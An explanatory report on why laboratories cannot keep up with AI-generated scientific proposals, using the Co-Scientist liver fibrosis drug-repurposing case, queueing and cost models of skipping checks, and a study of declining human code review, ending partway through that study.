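# Pressure to skip laboratory checks when AI proposes more than laboratories can test

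## What it means to check an AI proposal by experiment

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now propose drugs, materials and explanations of natural processes in large numbers. Each proposal is a claim about the physical world, and the usual way to check it is to make or do the thing proposed and measure the result. A computer can produce proposals in minutes or days, but laboratories often need weeks or years to test them. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay from Google DeepMind, which builds such systems, points out that many scientists already struggle to get time in experimental facilities. An organization with more proposals than it can test therefore has a reason to skip some of the tests or replace them with something easier.

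In this report, a *candidate* is anything an AI proposes that an experiment could confirm or refute, such as a molecule, a material, a recipe or a hypothesis. An *empirical check* means making or doing the thing proposed and measuring the result, rather than computing or judging whether it should work. The form of the check varies by field. In *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, Cory-Wright mentions reproducible experiments in physics, laboratory testing in biology and clinical trials in medicine.

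### Peltz's search for a liver fibrosis drug

In liver fibrosis, chronic injury causes the liver to fill with scar tissue, much of it collagen. The disease kills about a million people a year and has few treatments. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University School of Medicine, was looking for drugs developed for other diseases that doctors could repurpose to treat it. He gave the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google system of AI agents built on the Gemini language model. Some agents write hypotheses, and others criticize, rank and revise them.

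Peltz told Dolan (2025), in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, that he used a single prompt, in which he named the experimental method his laboratory had available and the area of interest, epigenomic changes in liver fibrosis. Epigenomic changes alter which genes are active without altering the DNA sequence. Co-Scientist suggested three drug targets: histone deacetylases (HDACs), enzymes that pack DNA more tightly; DNMT1, an enzyme that attaches chemical tags to DNA; and BRD4, a protein that helps cells read their genes. For comparison, Peltz chose two other targets from the literature, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

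Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) give the primary account of what happened next in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*. Peltz's laboratory grows miniature human livers, or organoids, from stem cells, a system Peltz (2024) had described earlier. Each organoid starts as 10,000 liver precursor cells in a tiny well. The researchers have engineered the cells so that any cell making collagen also makes a fluorescent protein. Three days later they add the drug under test along with TGFβ, a signalling molecule that triggers scarring. Over the following days and weeks they photograph the organoids, tracking the fluorescence to assess scarring and the number of cell nuclei to see whether the drug is poisoning the tissue.

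Vorinostat, an approved cancer drug that inhibits HDACs, blocked the scarring at a dose that did not harm the cells. So did three BRD4 inhibitors. The DNMT1 inhibitor did not reduce scarring and was toxic enough to rule out further development. Neither drug aimed at Peltz's own targets worked.

*Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026), by Co-Scientist's developer, Google DeepMind, describes this as a trial of five drugs, three from Co-Scientist and two from Peltz. According to the paper, Co-Scientist picked three kinds of target, which the laboratory tested with five compounds, and the paper covers 25 drugs in all. The company also says vorinostat blocked 91% of "a damage response". According to the breakdown in the preprint, *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* by Guan, Inchai and colleagues (2025), TGFβ altered the packaging of DNA around 636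 genes, and adding vorinostat reduced that number to 55. The 91% refers to this drop in the number of genes, not to a reduction in scar tissue.

### From proposal to replication

Several steps separate Peltz's prompt from a treatment, and people tend not to distinguish them when they say that an AI "found" a drug.

An AI proposal provides a claim definite enough to test. Co-Scientist's answer linked HDACs to the formation of myofibroblasts, the cells that produce scar collagen, and recommended measurements that could support or refute the idea. An answer like this can show that a candidate fits the published literature, but not that the literature is right. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the developers' main description of the system, that it depends on open-access papers of mixed quality and has little access to unpublished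 negative results.

A good answer also doesn't have to be new. In Kowatek's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, a repost of a New Scientist article, Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics objects that all the drugs were already well established as antifibrotic. Peltz searched a database of medical papers and found only two studies that directly investigated vorinostat for liver fibrosis, and his paper acknowledges a "very limited" body of earlier evidence, some of it from rodents. The two positions are fairly close, because a published result can go years with almost no follow-up. If O'Reilly is right, the case is weaker evidence that Co-Scientist can invent, but his objection doesn't affect the result of the test on human cells.

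Scoring by computer ranks candidates without new laboratory observations. Co-Scientist runs a tournament in which AI agents compare hypotheses, and the wins and losses feed an Elo rating, the method used to rank chess players. Over 203 research goals, Gottweis and colleagues found that the ratings rose the longer the system worked. Human experts' preferences on 11 problems appeared to agree with the ratings, but both the ratings and the preferences are judgments about text. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), cites a report by the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, that GPT-4 could not reliably separate correct from flawed outcomes when it acted as its own evaluator. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models may well judge better, but only measured outcomes can show how much better their *predictive validity* is, meaning how closely a score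 or test tracks the outcome one cares about.

Gottweis and colleagues report that experts picked the three liver hypotheses from the top of Co-Scientist's ranking. In a parallel project on acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, oncologists received 30 top-ranked drug candidates and chose five for the laboratory, of which three inhibited the cancer cells. Expert selection brings in knowledge that the ranking may lack, but it also makes the result harder to interpret. The five drugs had passed both the computer's ranking and the oncologists' judgment, so their success is weak evidence about the 25 that the oncologists did not choose.

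The making step was easy in the liver case because the drugs already existed and the laboratory only had to grow the organoids. With a new molecule or material, this step can be the hardest part of the work, and some candidates fail at it. Once chemists have confirmed the identity of the product, a successful synthesis shows that the substance can exist, though it may still be useless.

An experiment shows what happened in one particular set-up. In the organoid experiment, three drugs that the laboratory already knew to block scarring did so again, which showed that the test could detect a real effect. The researchers also repeated the key imaging in at least three batches with more than 30 organoids per treatment. But they added each drug at the same time as TGFβ, which tests whether the drug prevents scarring. Patients usually arrive with scars already formed, and Peltz told Dolan that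 his laboratory was still gathering data on established fibrosis. The organoids also lack immune cells, which matter in many liver diseases.

That gap affects the failures as well as the successes. EZH2 inhibitors had reduced fibrosis in two mouse models before one of the inhibitors failed in Peltz's organoids. The mice may have been a poor guide to human livers, or the organoids may have lacked something through which the drug acts; the experiment does not show which. Guan and colleagues note that many drugs for this disease looked promising before human trials and then failed in them.

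*Independent replication* means that people outside the control of whoever made the claim repeat the check with equipment that is also outside that control. Extra batches in Peltz's laboratory do not qualify, because a flaw in the cell line or the image analysis would recur in every batch. Twelve of the paper's 21 authors work for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Peltz has said that Google gave a small amount of money towards the tests. None of this suggests that the measurements are wrong, and other groups' rodent studies give vorinostat some outside support. Still, the comparison with Peltz's picks comes from one laboratory working with the company whose product did better. A second laboratory could rule out errors specific to the first, but if it used the same kind of organoid, it would not help answer the question about patients.

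### Reading the score of two out of three

The *hit rate* is the share of tested candidates that pass the test. Co-Scientist's hit rate was two out of three counting by target and four out of five counting by compound. Peltz's was zero out of two either way.

With only five targets, luck is a plausible explanation. If two of the five work, and the targets had been assigned at random, three to Co-Scientist and two to Peltz, the chance of Co-Scientist getting both working targets would be 3/5 × 2/4, or 30%. The comparison also included only one human scientist, Peltz, who by Dolan's account chose his two targets because they had more published support. It may therefore partly have measured how poorly the volume of publications predicts success in an organoid.

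A hit rate also means little without the *base rate*, the share of all candidates, tested or not, that are correct or useful. In Peltz's case, that is the fraction of all the epigenomic targets anyone might have named whose inhibition stops scarring. Nobody knows this fraction, and it can't be estimated from the 25 drugs in the paper because the researchers had reasons for including each of them. If half of all such targets would pass, someone guessing blindly three times would get two or more right half the time. If one in a hundred would pass, that would happen only about once in 3,400 attempts, and Co-Scientist's score would begin to look like skill.

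A *false positive* is a candidate that passes a score or a test but does not do what its proposer claimed. Co-Scientist ranked DNMT1 near the top, but the drug aimed at it turned out to be ineffective and toxic, so DNMT1 was a false positive of the ranking. However, the laboratory ruled out only one DNMT1 inhibitor, and another might fare differently. Vorinostat passed the organoid test, but if it does nothing for patients, it will have been a false positive of that test.

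*Checking capacity* is the number of candidates that a laboratory, an organization or a field can check to a stated standard in a given time. For Peltz's laboratory, the standard might be three batches of 30 organoids per drug. The definition includes the standard because a laboratory could otherwise triple its capacity by running one batch per drug instead of three. A batch takes about three weeks to grow and treat, while Co-Scientist generates its initial ideas within 15 minutes.

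Peltz used Co-Scientist as something close to an *oracle*, an AI system restricted to answering questions. It returned text, and people decided what to do about it. This arrangement limits what the system can do by itself, but it doesn't make the answers true, so Peltz still needed the organoids to find out which answers were correct.

### Why a proof is easier to check than a drug

In parts of mathematics, the shortage of checks almost disappears. A person or machine writes a theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. Ding and colleagues describe such programs as sound, meaning that they don't accept invalid proofs, and deterministic, meaning that they give the same proof the same verdict every time.

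Unlike the liver experiment, checking a proof by computer doesn't require making anything, because the computer checks the proof itself. The check has no measurement noise, so nobody needs three batches. Anyone with a copy of the file can repeat it on their own computer, so independent replication costs almost nothing. A mathematician with ten times as many proofs needs more computing time rather than more laboratory benches. The check also tests the author's exact claim, whereas an organoid stands in for a patient.

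Checking proofs by computer still requires someone to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, and much of mathematics has not yet been written in formal language. For mathematics that has not been formalized, Google DeepMind's Aletheia system relies on a second AI component that reads the proof in ordinary language and sends flaws back for revision, which is a weaker guarantee than a formal check. Thang Luong, who led that project, expects "proof indigestion" as AI systems produce results faster than people can review them. For formally checked proofs, at least, the shortage is of people's time to understand results that a computer has already confirmed.

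Software is in a similar position wherever running a program shows how good it is. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, generates algorithms, scores them automatically and creates new ones from the best. But the company concedes that when an algorithm describes a catalyst, a high score only makes the catalyst worth testing, and someone still has to make and measure it. Faster computers don't make cells grow or reactions finish sooner, so every improvement in generating candidates for chemistry or biology lengthens the queue for laboratory tests unless laboratories can also test more.

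### What to do with too many candidates

Suppose an organization has a thousand candidate drugs for liver fibrosis and can put only 25 through the organoid test. It could act on all thousand without testing any, which would require no lab work but leave it with no idea how many are wrong. It could test the 25 that the computer ranks highest. This gives it the best chance of finding a drug that works, if the ranking is any good, but it would learn little about the other 975. Testing 25 chosen at random would probably find fewer drugs that work, but it would give an unbiased estimate of how many of the thousand work, which the organization might then use to decide whether to trust the rest.

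Another option is to replace the organoids with a test cheap enough to run on all thousand candidates, and to accept that a pass is weaker evidence. Or the organization can try to increase its testing capacity by automating the laboratory. The most automated form is a *self-driving laboratory*, in which software chooses each experiment based on the results so far and robots carry it out. Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are investing in automated laboratories, which remain expensive and suit only some fields.

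## How a backlog of untested candidates builds up

A laboratory can eventually test a fixed set of a thousand candidates, but it may never catch up if an AI keeps adding more. Candidates join a queue at a rate *a*, and the laboratory can test them at a rate *m*, its checking capacity. While *a* is below *m*, the laboratory keeps up, apart from short waits when several candidates arrive together. Once *a* exceeds *m*, the backlog grows by *a* − *m* per unit of time, and the laboratory can test at most a fraction *m*/*a* of the candidates that arrive.

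Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 candidates a week and the laboratory can test 40. The backlog grows by 960 a week and reaches about 50,000 after a year. If the laboratory tested candidates in order of arrival, one that joined the queue at the end of that year would wait 24 years. Doubling capacity to 80 tests a week would still leave nearly 48,000 candidates waiting after the first year. To stop the backlog from growing, the laboratory would need 25 times its original capacity.

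Real laboratories don't test candidates in the order they arrive, and they drop most of the ones they don't expect to reach. A laboratory that can test 40 candidates a week could also avoid a backlog by asking the AI for only 40. Laboratories usually ask for more so they can pick the best 40 out of a thousand, which helps only if they have some way to tell good candidates from bad ones before testing them.

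### The slowest stage sets the rate

Several steps lie between a proposal and a usable result, and the step with the least capacity determines *m*. A laboratory might be able to synthesize 200 compounds a week, grow cells for 100 and measure 500, but have only one biologist, who can interpret 40 results a week. Its checking capacity would be 40 compounds a week, and a second measuring instrument would not increase it. Two more biologists would raise it to 100, the limit set by cell growth.

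A slow step doesn't necessarily limit how many candidates a laboratory can test. Peltz's liver organoids need about three weeks per batch, but a laboratory with more incubators and staff could grow more batches at the same time. The three weeks become a limit when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, because the laboratory can then run at most 17 rounds a year, however many incubators it has.

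Many of the slow steps in biomedical research have little to do with reasoning. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, lists cell cultures, waiting lists for instruments, and mouse colonies that take many months to breed. Some disease models give a first reading only once the animals have aged. Ethics and biosafety approvals add further months. In chemistry, the obstacle is often synthesis. Coley (2026) notes in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* that many molecules can take months or years to make. For physics and astronomy, DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, mentions limited beam time at accelerators and observing time at telescopes. DeBardeleben also counts the work around a measurement, such as preparing the specimen and passing a safety review.

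Expert judgment can also be the slowest step. Self-driving laboratories mainly automate running experiments, according to *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026), and a person still decides whether a proposed set of experiments is feasible and informative. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that experts could reduce the laboratory's workload in the short term by weeding out some proposals, but that only helps if they can read the proposals fast enough.

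Mathematicians are already running into this limit. According to DeBardeleben, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and, in October 2026, released 722 manuscripts the model had written. Many of the proofs are in a form that a computer can check. The others may contain errors, and people still have to review them and work the results into the rest of mathematics.

### Amdahl's law

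The queue describes a stream of candidates. For a single project, a rule from computer engineering called Amdahl's law gives the gain from speeding up one stage. If the stage takes a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Blekhman applies the law to research, supposing that literature review and hypothesis generation take 5% of a project. In a 100-week project, that is five weeks. If an AI does that part 100 times faster, the project still takes just over 95 weeks. Even if the AI does it instantly, the project takes 95 weeks, so the speed-up is at most about 5%.

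The 5% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If an AI also took over the coding, analysis and writing, and all of this work made up half the project, it could at most double the project's speed.

The law also assumes the other stages stay the same length, but a good idea can shorten them. Google DeepMind gives the example of José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, whose team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Before the team had published its answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days the system returned five explanations, with the team's own at the top. Google DeepMind thinks having this idea at the outset would have saved years. Most of the saving would presumably have come from skipping experiments on wrong ideas.

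### How many proposals reach the bench

Published counts show that far more candidates are proposed than tested, though a lack of laboratory capacity is only one of the reasons. In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) describe a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that studies baker's yeast. The team assembled about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast, and a program found 735 logical rules in them. A statistical model then linked the rules to measured levels of amino acids inside yeast cells, which produced 1,933 hypotheses covering 16 amino acids. Most of the hypotheses concern how a nutrient changes the yeast's resistance to chemical stress.

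The team tested seven hypotheses, about one in 276, in laboratory experiments with five of the amino acids. Robots did much of the work, but people still prepared solutions, moved some plates between machines and reviewed the experiments for safety. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that experiments remain costly despite the automation. The ratio is a poor measure of laboratory capacity, because the experiments were meant to show that the system worked and the team didn't need to test every hypothesis. It also depends on the cut-off for counting hypotheses. The team kept every association to which the model gave any weight, so a stricter threshold would have raised the share tested without any extra experiments.

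The team checked one further hypothesis, about proline and formic acid, without running a new experiment. An earlier experiment in its database had already used that combination as a control, and the data showed no sign of the predicted effect. Good records of past experiments can therefore remove some candidates from the backlog.

*A self-driving lab for discovering tunable and soluble organic lasers* (2025) reports a much higher share, with 51 of 252 candidate molecules explored, or about 20%. People designed these molecules, so the figure does not measure how fast an AI can propose candidates. *Inside a Self-Driving Lab for Materials Discovery*, a first-hand account by one of the researchers, explains that the team selected molecules by calculating their properties and giving priority to those likely to emit light at wavelengths above 500 nanometres, where there are relatively few examples.

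The robots could make and measure about 15 molecules a day, so the laboratory could probably have tested all 252 in about 17 days. The later stages would have been harder to complete. Two molecules showed especially promising near-infrared emission, but turning a molecule into a practical laser also requires device fabrication and long-term stability tests. According to the account, these would probably need even more repetitive experiments.

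### Whether a better AI needs fewer tests

A laboratory with a fixed goal needs fewer tests when more of an AI's candidates work. To find ten working drugs, it needs about 500 tests if 2% of the candidates work, and about 50 if 20% do. At 40 tests a week, that cuts the search from about three months to little more than a week.

A more accurate AI puts more good candidates in the queue. Out of 1,000 candidates a week, 20 would work at a 2% success rate and 200 at a 20% rate. If the laboratory tested 40 at random, it would find about one working candidate a week at the lower rate and eight at the higher, leaving about 19 and 192 undiscovered. The better the AI gets, the more an organization loses by ignoring the candidates it can't test. Even if 90% of the thousand worked, the organization would still have to find out which 100 didn't.

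DeBardeleben considers a broader version of this objection, that choosing and validating candidates both involve reasoning, so an AI that makes reasoning take less effort should do the same for both tasks. He accepts this, but answers that reasoning can't supply a measurement that nobody has made. It can still make each measurement more informative. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that an AI can compare far more past results with a hypothesis than any one person could, and so improve the design of the next experiment.

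Some laboratory results support the optimists. *Genesis* (2024) reports that the developers of Eve, a robot that carried out early-stage drug screening, used an economic model to compare its way of selecting compounds with standard screening, and found that Eve's did better. In *Scaling Science*, Yuheng Ding (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model on records of past chemical reactions, including failures. The conditions it recommended for making new materials succeeded 89% of the time, against 78% for conditions that people chose. This halves the failures but reduces the number of attempts needed per success by only about 12%, because most attempts already worked.

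Ding also cites a less encouraging protein-design study, BindCraft, whose researchers found many false positives when they screened their designs with AlphaFold3, a program that predicts molecular structures. Coley, a chemical engineer at MIT, writes that the top-scoring molecules from AI design often underperform once made.

The yeast experiments had mixed results as well. One of the seven hypotheses held up: adding arginine made caffeine more harmful to the yeast. Another held up in part. In three cases the effect was the opposite of the one predicted, and in two the nutrient made little difference. The system generally proposed its highest-weighted hypothesis for each amino acid, so these should have been among its better guesses. But seven tests are too few to estimate a hit rate reliably, and some of the tests in which the prediction failed still revealed effects that look new.

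### How AI research ideas fare once people carry them out

The best-controlled evidence comes from computing, where carrying out an idea means writing code and running it. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea to carry out. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Participants could adjust details of the experiments but not the idea's central method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote up their results as short papers. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

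In an earlier study, reviewers had scored the same ideas on paper. The average scores, out of 10, changed as follows.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored well above the human ideas but ended slightly below them. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. With only 43 projects, the final gap between the two groups wasn't statistically significant on any measure. The experiment therefore gives good reason to think that reviewers overrated the AI ideas on paper, but it doesn't establish that the AI ideas were worse.

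The reviewers' comments suggest why the scores fell. When they read a proposal, they often assumed that the method would work and rarely examined the experimental design closely. Once they saw results, they noticed weak baselines, heavy computing requirements and methods that barely improved on simpler ones. In most cases, proposal scores also correlated only weakly with scores after execution. This is a problem for an organization that hopes to run fewer tests, because it has only proposals for most of the ideas in its backlog.

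The study covered ideas for prompting language models, and Anthropic has since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet several times. Si, Hashimoto and Yang note that wet-lab projects had typically tested only one or two AI-generated ideas each, which is too few for such a comparison. The same pattern may or may not hold for drugs or materials, where an idea can also fail because nobody can make the proposed drug or material.

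Newer models do better when they can learn from results. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns a model's ideas into code, runs the experiments and feeds the results back to the model. On one of the two tasks, more than 90% of the ideas from Claude 4.5 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet ran successfully, meaning that the experiment gave a valid result, even if it was a bad one.

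The first task was to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The search for better ideas cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took 2.1. The second task was to train a small model to solve mathematics problems. Ten rounds of search raised accuracy from a baseline of 48.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course. Only Opus kept finding better ideas as the search went on, while Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early.

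To reach these gains, each model proposed 500 ideas on the mathematics task and 800 on the other. A cluster of processors can run that many experiments in parallel, but a laboratory that can run 40 a week would need 12 to 20 weeks to test one model's ideas on one task, and it would have to wait for each round to finish before starting the next.

### Whether ideas were ever scarce

Some scientists doubt that AI created the backlog. Coley writes that the bottleneck "is not a lack of ideas" but the work of making and testing things, and Google DeepMind agrees that most scientists have plenty of ideas. On this view, *a* was already larger than *m* before AI, which has only made the queue easier to see. A chemist who thinks of 400 plausible molecules a week and can test 40 leaves 90% of them untested. If AI raises the number of ideas to 1,000, the untested share rises to 96%, but the chemist still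 tests 40 molecules and finds at least as many good ones as before, provided the extra ideas are no worse.

Before AI proposed candidates, turning an idea into a full proposal took an expert's time, so most ideas never got that far and nobody had to turn them down. DeBardeleben observes that institutions could more easily leave their priorities unstated when expert time limited the number of proposals. An AI can supply a rationale and a suggested experiment with every candidate, so the institution has many more explicit decisions to make about what to test.

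In some parts of mathematics, ideas seem to have been scarce. The degree–diameter problem asks for the largest possible network in which each point has a limited number of connections and any two points are within a set number of steps of each other. A computer can check a proposed network exactly, and a public table lists the records for 126 versions of the problem. DeBardeleben counts 192 new records between the start of 2026 and 7 October, spread over 80 of those versions. The burst coincided with the arrival of AI-assisted search, but he cautions that data for earlier years are incomplete and that the timing doesn't prove AI was the cause. If it was, progress had been limited by a shortage of good candidates, since checking them was already easy.

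*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* predicts that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how well they can remove their validation bottlenecks.

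## Why organizations act on untested answers

An untested candidate can do harm only when an organization publishes it, builds on it, sells it or gives it to patients. Whether skipping the test is a mistake depends on how much time and money the test would take and how much harm an error would do.

Suppose an AI's answer is right with probability 0.9. Acting on it gains 100 if it is right and loses *L* if it is wrong. A perfect test costs 10, including any loss from the delay. Without the test, the organization can expect 90 − 0.1*L*. With the test, it acts only if the answer is right, so it can expect 90 − 10 = 80. Testing is therefore the better choice when *L* exceeds 100. In general, if the answer is right with probability *p* and the test costs *c*, testing is better when (1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

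Now suppose the organization bears only a fifth of the loss, and the rest falls on patients, customers or other scientists. It will test only when *L* exceeds 500, so for any loss between 100 and 500 it skips tests that would benefit society. If *L* is 300, for example, skipping the test leaves the organization 4 better off and society as a whole 20 worse off.

These thresholds rise as the AI improves. If the AI is right half the time, an organization that bears the whole loss should test whenever an error would cause a loss of more than 20. At 99% accuracy, the threshold is 1,000, or 5,000 for an organization that bears a fifth of the loss. The pressure to skip tests is therefore strongest when the AI is accurate, and skipping some of them is sensible.

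A backlog raises the thresholds too. If the cost of 10 consists of 4 for laboratory work and 6 for a six-week wait, a queue that extends the wait to 26 weeks raises the cost to 30. Even an organization that bears the whole loss will then skip the test unless *L* exceeds 300. A weak test also raises the thresholds. If a test costs 10 but catches only half of the wrong answers, it is worth running only when *L* exceeds 200.

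### A model of an economy short of checks

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can work across most kinds of task.) It ranks tasks from the easiest to automate, at *i* = 0, to the hardest, at *i* = 1, and gives each task two costs.

The *cost to automate* is *i*/*K*, where *K* combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. As *K* grows, this cost falls for every task.

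The *cost to verify* is *w* × *t*/*S*, where *w* is an expert checker's wage, *t* is the feedback delay (the time until we learn whether the result was right), and *S* is the checker's experience. The delay might be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment. Experience makes checking faster but also raises wages. If wages rise proportionally faster than experience, the most experienced checkers cost more per check.

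Firms automate a task when automation costs less than a human wage. They can afford to verify the work when checking it costs less than their budget for verification. The *verifiable share* is the fraction of tasks that meet both conditions. The *measurability gap* is the fraction that AI can do for less than a human wage minus the fraction that people can afford to check.

Suppose AI can cheaply do 60% of tasks, people can afford to check 50%, and 35% fall into both groups. The gap between the first two figures is 10 percentage points, but 25% of all tasks are ones that AI can cheaply do and people can't afford to check. The gap is smaller because it subtracts the 15% of tasks that people can afford to check but AI can't yet do cheaply. If computing power grows until AI can cheaply do every task, and people can still afford to check only 50%, the gap and the share of tasks that AI can do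 but people can't check both become 50%.

Firms don't necessarily leave the unaffordable tasks alone. They save money by automating, and each firm compares the cost of checking with its own losses from failure. Catalini and colleagues have the firm choose *B* to minimize

*C*(*B*) + *ℓ*(1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*(*B*))*A*

where *C*(*B*) is the cost of checking, *ℓ* is how much of the damage the firm has to pay for, *τ* is how closely the AI's work matches what people intended, *s* is the verifiable share and *A* is the amount of work that AI does. When *ℓ* is close to zero, the firm spends as little on checking as it can. This is the problem of the organization that bears a fifth of the loss, taken to its limit. The firm checks more if it uses more AI, since more is at stake, and less if the AI is better aligned with its intentions. It also ignores the help that its checks give to other firms.

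This is a theory, and Catalini and colleagues haven't fitted its parameters to data. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) describes their work as a working paper. They sketch several extensions, including the account of why markets underspend on verification, and leave the full formal treatment for a later version.

### Where the model fits laboratories badly

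The formula for the cost to verify counts a long wait as time when an expert is responsible and paid. That may describe an investment manager, but nobody has to watch Peltz's organoids the whole time they grow. The formula also leaves out reagents and instruments. Experience may help a chemist guess a result, but it doesn't make cells grow faster. When Si, Hashimoto and Yang had people carry out AI research ideas, the results fell well short of what expert reviewers had expected from the proposals.

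A more serious problem is that the model counts only verified AI work as output, so an untested answer that happens to be right contributes nothing. In the opening example, untested answers were right nine times out of ten and well worth acting on when errors did little harm. Leaving out this benefit makes skipping checks look worse for society than it often is.

The model also predicts that people will become worse at checking as AI takes over the junior work they used to learn from. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray mentions research cited in the paper that found employment fell by around 16% among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. That fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence of how well the remaining workers check.

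Catalini and colleagues' point about liability applies to laboratories better than the rest of their argument. They expect firms to pay for expert checks in fields such as healthcare, where failure is expensive for the firm, and to skip them where harm is diffuse or enforcement is weak. By that reasoning, a company would be more careful with a drug it is about to sell than with a hypothesis it publishes for others to follow up.

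*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) offers a rival model, in which each worker decides whether to hand a task to AI and how thoroughly to check the result. A small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can make the worker switch abruptly between doing the task, delegating it with checks and delegating it without checks. The simple calculation above also produces an abrupt switch. If an error costs 200 and a test costs 10, testing is worthwhile when the AI is right 94% of the time but not when it is right 96%. A modest software update could therefore lead an organization to go from testing every answer to testing none.

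### Races and the cost of waiting

A scientist who stops to check a result may lose credit for it to a rival. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied this in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database with objective measures of their quality. Structures with more scientific potential attracted more competition, and teams finished them faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs put less emphasis on publishing first, which suggests that the incentive causes at least some of the rushing. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the database began in 1971.

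Projects that finish second in a race to publish are nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal, and their papers receive 21% fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*. But Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that the losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. iSchools reports that the 877 structural biologists they surveyed significantly overestimated both the chance of losing a race and how much losing would hurt them.

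That mistake can be enough to make a test seem not worth running. Suppose an extra month of checking raises the chance of losing by ten percentage points. If losing takes away a fifth of a result worth 100, the month lowers the result's expected value by 2. A scientist who believes the loser gets nothing will estimate a drop of 10, as much as the cost of the whole test in the opening example.

These biologists rushed their measurements but didn't skip them, so the study is only indirect evidence about untested AI answers. It also concerns credit for publication, whereas funding creates pressure mainly through timing. If investors decide in March and the test result is due in June, a company that waits for the result has nothing to show them. A company that claims success in March may have spent the money before anyone finds out the claim was wrong.

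Rivalry can also make organizations less careful than they would all prefer to be. Catalini and colleagues describe countries that care about their lead over each other as well as their own capability, and they extend the argument to AI companies. If making AI safer slows its progress, anyone who does it alone falls behind. Each therefore does less to make AI safe than they would all choose together.

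Waiting for laboratory tests can do harm even when an organization has no rival. With a disease as deadly as liver fibrosis, patients die while an effective drug is delayed, but giving them an ineffective or toxic drug harms them too. An organization can usually see the expense of a delay in its own budget straight away, whereas the harm from an error is uncertain, comes later and may fall on someone else.

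### Trust and tired reviewers

A run of good answers also makes testing look less worthwhile, sometimes by more than it should. An AI that is wrong one time in ten has about a 12% chance of getting 20 answers in a row right. If the organization then decides that the AI is 99% accurate, it will stop testing answers where an error would cost 500, even though at the true accuracy of 90% those tests are worth five times what they cost. Skipping tests makes the AI's record look even better, because unnoticed errors count as successes.

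*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. It also cites randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI left the developers worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding faults, and on average didn't save them significant time. People who rely on AI may therefore find it harder to check its work later.

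Fatigue is hard to distinguish from a shortage of time. Reviewers who receive twice as many proposals may approve more of them with little scrutiny because they are tired, have come to trust the source, or have sensibly decided which ones deserve attention. Records from a software company show how reviewers behaved under that load, but not their reasons.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

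In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

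Output per active developer roughly doubled, and the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| | Earlier level | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
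| Share with only a silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

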